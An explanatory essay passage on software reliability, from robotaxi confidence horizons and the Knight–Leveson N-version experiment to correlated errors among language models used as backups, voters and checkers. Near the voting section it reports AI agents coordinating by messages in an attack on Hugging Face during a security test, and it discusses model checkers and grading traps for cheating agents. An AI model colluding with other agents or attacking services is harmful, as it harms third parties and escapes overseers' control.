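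The 3/n rule assumes that one mile is independent of the next. If an assessor doubts this, confidence can eventually fall as failure-free miles add up, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A perfect record may only mean that the cars keep repeating similar, easy miles. A few failures can allow confidence to grow again, because they suggest that the driving was varied enough to expose faults.

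### Expanding a fleet step by step

Operators can't wait 33 years, so they start with a few cars and add more while nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much confidence this justifies. They work out how likely the fleet is to get through a limited future period without a mishap, meaning an accident that the self-driving system causes. They don't try to prove that the long-run accident rate is low enough.

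They begin with P, the probability, judged before operation starts, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, they assume nothing about how dangerous it is and take the worst case. A very dangerous fault would probably have caused a mishap already, and a very mild one is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst case lies in between. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all its past operation without a mishap, and let the future period contain k times as much operation as the past. The probability of a mishap in that period is then

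(1 − P) × x(1 − xᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)x)

and the worst case is the largest value this takes for any x between 0 and 1. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, it is just under 5%. A fixed fleet that has run for one year without a mishap can therefore run for another five with 95% confidence. The researchers call this period the confidence horizon.

A growing fleet reaches the same amount of operation sooner. When an operator adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon is only √(k + 1) − 1 times the past period. The table gives horizons for 95% confidence after one year without a mishap.

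| P | Fixed fleet | Steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 0.82 | 1 year | 0.4 years |
| 0.90 | 3 years | 1 year |
| 0.92 | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 0.93 | 10 years | 2.3 years |

Raising P from 0.90 to 0.93 more than triples the horizon, although few experts could justify choosing one value over the other. The mathematics is careful, but the longest horizons depend mostly on what the assessor believed before the first trip.

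In one of the researchers' examples, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon falls to about 10 months as soon as growth begins. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months, which gives the operator more time to reconsider.

Another example starts with one test car, an 80% belief that it is safe enough, and a requirement of 90% confidence, which gives k = 3. After one month without a mishap, the operator can run three cars for a month and then, if there is still no mishap, nine. After three months, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. No past operation supports the first month, when the risk of a mishap is 20% in the worst case, so the operator needs other evidence before starting.

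The method assumes that the vehicle and the way people use it do not change. It also assumes that mishaps on different trips are independent and equally likely, so summer driving cannot substitute for winter driving. The operator needs good reasons for P before the cars reach the road. The method also requires that no mishap has occurred, because a single one destroys the confidence built up so far.

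Bishop and colleagues think these conditions are realistic for something like a driverless truck in a mine, which has a simple task and a controlled site. A robotaxi is far too complex for anyone to be confident that it has no dangerous fault. For robotaxis, the researchers replace "no fault" with an accident rate below some very small limit. This approximation works only while the expected number of accidents at that limit is close to zero. In the example with test cars, the limit is one accident per 100 million kilometres, and the approximation holds for about a million kilometres. The fleet of 3,000 cars would drive that far in a day and a half.

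### When the software changes

Robotaxi companies update their software often, and miles driven on an earlier version may not be valid evidence that the new one is reliable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that evidence for a reliability claim has to come from the same version of the software, and that reusing data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components because nobody can explain well enough how they work.

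Under this rule, a company that updates monthly would never collect enough evidence. The fleet of 3,000 cars drives 13.5 million miles in a month. Even if no one died in that month, the company could conclude only that the death rate is below 22 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the average for human drivers.

The strict rule seems too pessimistic for a small change, such as a corrected label on a map. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an operator could still count the miles driven before an update if it shows convincingly that the update does not reduce safety. Showing this is much harder for a learned model, because retraining it to correct one mistake can cause another. They warn that repeated repairs might make the failure rate fluctuate without lowering it.

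A newer method gives partial weight to evidence from earlier conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with this belief and the driving record.

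In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 safe summer scenarios, confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 rises from 84.4% with no winter evidence to 89.9% with 1,000 winter scenarios. Further winter scenarios add less and less, and confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. The software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave updates to future work. If a learned driver were updated, 1,000 scenarios from the old version could replace more or fewer than 120 from the new one, depending on how sure the assessor is that the update did no harm.

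Even a small chance that an update is unsafe can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, and the other 10% have an accident on one in 100. Without further information, a passenger on a new model faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the unsafe models.

A short trial reduces this risk quickly. A model that crashes on one flight in a hundred has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights safely, so after 500 safe flights the passenger's risk falls to about one in 135,000. An operator can screen software updates for gross faults in the same way. But a model that crashes on one flight in 100,000, a hundred times as often as the good models, would still pass 99.5% of the time.

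## Twenty-seven versions of one program: the Knight and Leveson experiment

Testing can rarely show that one complex program is safe enough, as the robotaxi figures illustrate. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed combining several programs instead. In their method, N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

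By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates of this approach expected voting among the versions to make up for testing each one less. One suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

All of this relied on the versions failing independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. They published their test of the independence assumption in 1986.

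### The experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe how 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers counted a failure if any of the program's 241 true-or-false outputs, which included intermediate results, was wrong.

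The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might have filtered out the shared faults they were looking for.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, using 15 computers on and off from May to September 1984. A 28th program, already tested on several million cases in an earlier project, supplied the correct answers. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about 20 years of use.

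The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, slightly more than the other 26 combined.

### How often versions failed together

Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The table breaks down both figures, with the expected numbers calculated from each version's failure rate.

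| Versions failing on the same input | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 to 8 | Less than 0.01 | 361 |

Chance alone could not plausibly explain the difference. If the versions had failed independently, the number of joint failures would have had a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level required only 2.33.

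A shared teacher or local habit could not explain the joint failures either, because they involved versions from both universities. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

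Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program included ordinary slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures.

The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. The angles 0.5° and 1° have cosines of 0.99996 and 0.99985, which both round to 1.000 at three decimal places, so a program that compares rounded cosines can treat different angles as the same.

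Other programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180° if that point is between the other two and 0° if it is at either end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson blamed the shared faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and tests catch most random slips, leaving behind the misunderstandings that many people share. If so, careful testing could make each version more reliable while raising the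 proportion of its remaining faults that other versions share.

### Some inputs are harder than others

A mathematical explanation had appeared a year earlier. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, imagine a large population of programmers who could write the program. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version chosen at random from this population fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, both versions fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

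P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one version, so if two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability E[θ]². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 for a tenth of inputs and 0 for the rest. One version then fails on 1% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1% of inputs, ten times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. When one version fails, the input must come from the difficult tenth, so the other version has a 10% chance of failing too, instead of 1%.

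Keeping the teams apart cannot remove this effect, because the calculation already assumes they had no contact. The coupling factor here is the difficulty of the problem, whereas the coupling factors at Eastern Air Lines were the stock room and procedure that the mechanics shared.

Voting still helps in this example. A vote of three versions fails on 0.28% of inputs, compared with 1% for a single version. It would fail on only 0.03% if the failures were independent.

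Eckhardt and Lee also calculated failure rates for larger groups of versions, using an invented but plausible distribution of difficulty in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Using five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. To get below one failure in a billion inputs, a designer would need 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

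Adding versions can make a majority vote more likely to be wrong on inputs where most programmers go wrong. If 60% of the population fails on an input, a vote of three is wrong about 65% of the time and a vote of 21 about 83%. Similarly, asking more users to rate a chatbot can make the result less reliable if they like its flattery. If no more than half of the population fails on any input, however, voting is on average at least as good as a single version.

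Designers cannot normally use the formula to predict a new system's reliability, because estimating θ(x) requires many versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions, and the average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.4, so nearly all the joint failures came from the variance term.

### Making different inputs difficult

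Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from the same population and use the same methods. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller let the methods differ. One team might have to use a different programming language or test its work in a different way, which could change the inputs it finds difficult. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties under the two methods, then

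P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult under both methods. It is negative if inputs that are difficult under one method tend to be easy under the other, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent.

Suppose that each method has θ = 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so each version fails on 1% of inputs. If the same tenth is difficult for both methods, a version from each will fail together on 0.1% of inputs, as before. If the two difficult groups overlap only as much as expected by chance, on 1% of all inputs, the versions fail together on 0.01% of inputs, the same as under independence. If the groups do not overlap, the versions never fail together.

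The result shows what a designer should aim for, but not how to achieve it. Two methods can differ in ways unrelated to the difficult inputs. For instance, changing the programming language does little to help someone who has misunderstood the geometry. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three languages, and found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

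### The dispute

Avizienis, by then a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming, arguing that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise. They believed a disciplined process with strict rules on communication and more thorough testing would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service. They also thought the task was too small to allow much diversity, since the specification was six pages long and one student had solved it in 327 lines.

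As evidence, they cited a study by UCLA and Honeywell in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had followed the method Avizienis had published. Their average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in Kelly's earlier experiment, although Kelly may have chosen unusually hard tests. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, because the students had already tested their own programs. In a separate study of eight versions, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that led to joint failures.

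The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which gave the programmers less freedom to differ. More importantly, the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults rather than joint failures. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson had found many such cases in their own data. A low count of identical faults therefore does not show that failures are independent, and the published UCLA results included no test of independence.

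Joseph raised a better objection to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that a voter can detect the disagreement, so the system gives a wrong answer only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed.

Each side is right about a different kind of system. Detecting a disagreement is enough on the Gothenburg railway, where the signals turn red if the two programs disagree, and on the A310, where the flap control disconnects and the crew use backup procedures. An interceptor or a fly-by-wire aircraft has to keep working, so disagreement without a majority is little better than a wrong answer. The distinction did not affect the results of this experiment, which were identical when Knight and Leveson repeated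 the vote separately on each output.

The critics were right that results from one small task and 27 students cannot be generalized to all software. Knight and Leveson had said in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs. But the critics had no data for their stronger claim, that a disciplined process would make the versions fail independently. The best evidence came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to UCLA's and had Kelly on its team. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

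### What the experiment refuted

The experiment refuted the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, so an engineer cannot calculate the reliability of a combined system by multiplying the versions' failure rates. The experiment did not show that diversity has no benefit, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that it did.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average version failed on 702 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, with voting, failed on about 37. Voting therefore reduced failures substantially, by a factor of about 19, although the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. In NASA's experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. In the beta-factor model, a pair of Knight and Leveson's versions had a β of about 0.02, while two copies of one program would have a β close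 to 1.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that the averages hide a wide range. Versions 3 and 20 failed together 325 times, so any group of three that included both failed at least that often. Nineteen of the 27 versions failed fewer than 325 times on their own. The average for single versions is also high mainly because of version 22, and the median version failed only 97 times.

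A buyer could not have known in advance how reliable each version was, though. Even a program as bad as version 22 has about a one-in-seven chance of passing 200 random tests. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against ending up with an unusually poor program. It is less clear whether diversity is worth the price, because the money for two extra versions could instead pay for more testing of one, and few experiments have compared these options.

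Using diverse versions to prove that a system is safe is hardest where safety requirements are strictest. US regulators expect critical aircraft systems to have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule from the robotaxi section, showing this through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by multiplying the failure rates of several less reliable versions, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at these reliability levels either.

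Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations help catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise reach every version.

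## Language models as backups and checkers: how often they fail together

An operator can rent a second language model from another company the same day, whereas Knight and Leveson had to recruit 27 students to get 27 versions of one program. The second model can take over when the first is unavailable, vote with it, or check its answers. To cover an outage, it only needs to be running and reasonably good. To be useful for voting or checking, it also has to be right on questions that the first model gets wrong, but it often gets those questions wrong too.

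### Why plain agreement misleads

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of how often they fail together, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. If each is right on 95% of questions and their errors are independent, they agree on at least 90% of the questions.

Suppose each model errs on 5% of questions and both err on the same 1%. The table shows how different measures describe this pair.

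| Measure | This pair | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which both are right or both are wrong | 92% | 90.5% |
| Chance that the second model errs when the first does | 20% | 5% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.16 | 0 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.42 | 0 |

Joint errors are four times as common as chance would produce, yet the first measure barely changes. The Pearson correlation scores each answer as right or wrong. For two models with the same error rate p, it is

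ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each model has a hidden score on each question, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that a model errs when its score falls below a cut-off. It is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. When errors are rare, it is much higher than the Pearson correlation for the same answers, so correlations from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same measure.

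In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) grouped 15 models by how often they chose the same option on 305 multiple-choice questions. The four strongest, from four different companies, formed a tight cluster. But each answered more than 85% of the questions correctly, so they would have agreed often even if their errors had been independent.

### How often models make the same mistake

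*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
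| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against human ratings. The average correlation between the errors of two models from different companies was about 0.65.

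Models from the same company shared more errors, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the researchers knew the models' designs, a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also shared more errors. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for an average pair.

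An operator who replaces both models with more accurate ones should expect the remaining errors to overlap more. That doesn't make a weak model a better backup, because the 74% applies only to questions that both models miss, and accurate models miss fewer.

Some of the overlap in errors may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues note that one wrong option may be closer to the truth than the others, so better models may choose it. A faulty answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Even after expert review, Manrique and colleagues found an option in their own test that read "thirty percent (10%)".

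Choosing a backup or checker from another company is only a modest safeguard against shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

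### Predicting shared errors from ordinary text

Operators would like to choose a backup model without first grading thousands of answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors with file compression. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models. Compression programs shorten text by finding repeated patterns, so two answers that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. They shuffled the bytes of each answer to estimate how much of this effect came only from using the same characters, and removed that part.

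They then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this for chance, allowing for each model's error rate and for how tempting other models found each question's wrong answers:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If a pair gives the same wrong answer in 40% of these cases and chance would produce 25%, κ is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2.

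Pairs of models whose text was less similar shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in text and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Average κ fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared errors, so two models that express different opinions may still make the same mistakes.

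The effect is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The method could help an operator shortlist models, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether models chosen this way perform better together.

### When every model is wrong

A vote among models can only select one of their answers. A router, which sends each question to the model that seems most likely to get it right, has the same limit. If every model is wrong, the result is wrong too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the company Kaikaku, measures how often every model is wrong and calls this rate β. The beta-factor model uses β for a different quantity, the share of one unit's failures that disable the whole group, so "all-wrong rate" is a clearer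 name for Chen's quantity.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems with open answers. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model missed 16.4% of the problems, and on about a third of those, every other model was wrong too. That share is the closest equivalent to the beta factor.

Chen also fitted a statistical model to the tetrachoric correlations between pairs, which averaged 0.78. It predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%, so the real rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3%. An earlier version of the analysis used Pearson correlations and made the real rate look 32 times as high as predicted, a result Chen now calls spurious.

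Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group fail at once. The table shows two hypothetical pools of three models, A, B and C, on four equally common kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | B | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | B and C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and both models in any pair are wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in pool 1 and never in pool 2. A majority vote is right 75% of the time in pool 1 and only 25% in pool 2. An operator therefore has to test the whole group on the same questions, and also test the voting rule.

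Chen attributes the excess to problems that are hard for every model, like the difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of joint failure. That is plausible, but 17 problems are few, and a faulty answer key would also make all 67 models look wrong. If about ten of the 17 problems had faulty keys, the real rate would fall to the predicted rate, although removing those problems would also lower the prediction.

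The pattern recurred in programming, where 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 hard problems (7.9%, with an interval from 2.6% to 17.6%). But on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models missed the same 10 of 79 questions.

Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 people guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that all of them miss is about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share, and most work outside tests isn't multiple choice.

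### Outvoting an error

In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions but that no unsupervised voting rule can recover it. But the 98.4% is weak evidence of that knowledge, because 15 random guessers would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

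Voting can help, so the researchers' claim that it does not is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which were right on an average of 74.6% of the questions. An operator who knows which model is best should use it, but one who doesn't would usually do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate. If 15 models of average accuracy had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This average overstates the problem if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer counts as full agreement.) The vote also gave the weakest model, with 57.7% accuracy, as much weight as the strongest.

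Chen separated these two effects. Across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, a vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. But when the models were about equally good, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model. The errors of different models correlated at 0.42 in that test, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that groups of different models had low enough error correlations for voting to work, mainly on classification tasks, where answers are easy to count.

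More voters add less than their number suggests. A common formula converts N correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

However large N becomes, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | Voters | Equivalent independent voters | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.9 | *Odds Law* (2026) |
| 0.3 | 8 | 2.6 | *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) |
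| 0.591 | 30 | 1.65 | *Shared Item-Level Error* |

Only the last correlation was measured, in the small models that made numerical estimates. The formula describes how steady the average of the votes is, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* points out that a large vote still reaches the right answer if shared difficulties never make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right.

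*Model Capability Dominates* tested a simple way to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt by the same model a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but it did not work. Voting over repeated attempts corrects only random slips. If a model slips at random on 5% of its attempts at any question, a vote of three attempts is wrong only 0.7% of the time, but if it always fails on the same 5% of questions, the vote is still wrong on 5%.

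### Can a vote tolerate a correlation of 0.99?

In January 2026, Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the company Lyzr made a much more optimistic claim in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Lyzr's system splits a task into small steps, gives each step to several language-model agents, and takes a vote. The researchers say that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, can meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 failures per million even if their errors have a correlation of about 0.99.

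This can't be right, because at a correlation of 1 all the agents fail together and the vote is wrong 5% of the time. The mistake is in the algebra. The paper gives an upper limit on the failure rate of a vote:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

Here p is one agent's error rate and P is the failure rate of the vote if errors are independent. Setting this equal to the target T and solving for the correlation gives

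ρ = (T − P) / (p − P)

Patel and colleagues instead give (p − T)/(p − P), which is one minus the correct answer. With 11 agents, P is 5.8 per million, so the vote misses the target even at zero correlation. With 13 agents, P is about 1.0 per million, and the tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

The table applies the paper's formula to 13 agents. It uses the paper's correlations of 0.08 for agents from different model families, 0.18 for one model with its randomness setting varied, and 0.42 for one model without that variation.

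| Error correlation | Failures per million | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 147 |
| 0.08 | 4,000 | 1,180 |
| 0.18 | 9,000 | 2,650 |
| 0.42 | 21,000 | 6,180 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 | 14,560 |

The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that correlated agents either all fail together or act independently. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the hidden scores of the tetrachoric measure instead, and derives the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters:

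Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √r)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the tetrachoric correlation. With p = 0.05, a Pearson correlation of 0.08 corresponds to r of about 0.26, and the formula gives roughly 600 failures per million. Even on this more favourable assumption, the failure rate for different model families is more than 170 times the target.

Patel and colleagues report that their system reached 3.4 failures per million in three business uses. But they state in their appendix that the failure rates follow from the formula for independent errors, so the rates appear to be calculated rather than counted. By the 3/n rule from the robotaxi section, demonstrating that rate would take about 880,000 graded steps without a failure.

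The system also starts with only five agents and, by its stated rule, adds more only if fewer than 60% agree, so three agents with the same wrong answer can settle the vote before the other eight join. The paper acknowledges that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

Voting formulas also assume that agents do not influence one another. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during a security test. The evaluation organisation METR found that the agents had exchanged messages, so this was not purely a common-cause failure.

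### Models that check other models

A checker that works out its own answers and compares them with a model's misses an error when it makes the same one. Suppose the model gets 200 questions wrong and the checker also gets 100 of those wrong. If the checker chooses the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those 100, the rate on Helm, it passes 60 of the model's 200 errors.

When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever it could not answer the question correctly itself. How often a checker approves answers is therefore a misleading measure of its value. Operators can test a checker better by giving it known errors and counting how many it finds.

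Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models judge whether work met written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks, partly because the models differed in strictness. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements.

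Even a low overlap can be higher than chance. If overlap means the errors two checkers share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, two independent checkers would overlap by about 5% if each erred on 10% of items, and by about 18% if each erred on 30%. The figures therefore show that a second checker can catch many of the first one's errors, but not that the two err independently.

A second review by the same model can also be useful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the defects found in two reviews by one model overlapped by 52.2%. If each review lists ten defects, that means about seven of the 13 distinct defects are on both lists, and each list has three that the other lacks. Some of the three that only the second review found may be false alarms, but the others are defects that the first review missed.

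The operator must also decide how many checkers have to approve. Suppose three checkers each pass 10% of faulty payments and block 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to approve lets through 0.1% of the faulty payments but blocks 27% of the good ones. If half of each checker's wrong approvals come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% of the faulty payments still get through. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose how many approvals to require, based on how serious each kind of mistake is.

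### Checks by tools and formal rules

A conventional program can often check a model's answer without being prone to the same errors. A calculator can check a sum, and a test suite can run code that a model has written. In the Colombian law study, only about half of the legal provisions that the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or nonexistent. Looking up each citation in an official register would catch the invented provisions, but not the real ones that don't apply to the case.

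Reliable tests can also make a group of models more useful than a vote does. The best model solved 82.5% of Chen's programming problems, while 92.1% were solved by at least one of the 18 models. An operator that could test every program thoroughly could keep one that worked for each of those problems and reach 92.1%. Ordinary tests are less complete than Chen's grading, so the real gain would be smaller.

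*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of rewriting a grading model's instructions to bring its verdicts closer to human experts'. Improvement levelled off, but fixed structural rules succeeded. The system also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. One of its graders is still a language model, and the fixed rules only limit the harm from that grader's mistakes.

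A rule-based checker depends on what it receives. *Grading the Graders* (2026) examines a checker that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use, because the model being checked chose which smaller problems to send it. Sometimes the model sent the wrong ones, and sometimes the final answer never reached the checker. Even a formal proof shows only that the written statement is true, so if the model mistranslates the user's question into that statement, a valid proof will still leave the user with a wrong answer. A person or a separate system therefore has to check the translation.

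### Backups during an outage

The case for a second model is strongest when the first gives no answer at all. Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's outages come from a shared cause, such as a cloud region that both use, the beta-factor formula gives about 4.6 hours, which is still only about a tenth of the downtime with one service. The two models would miss the same legal questions, but that matters little here because most users would rather have the second model's answer than none.

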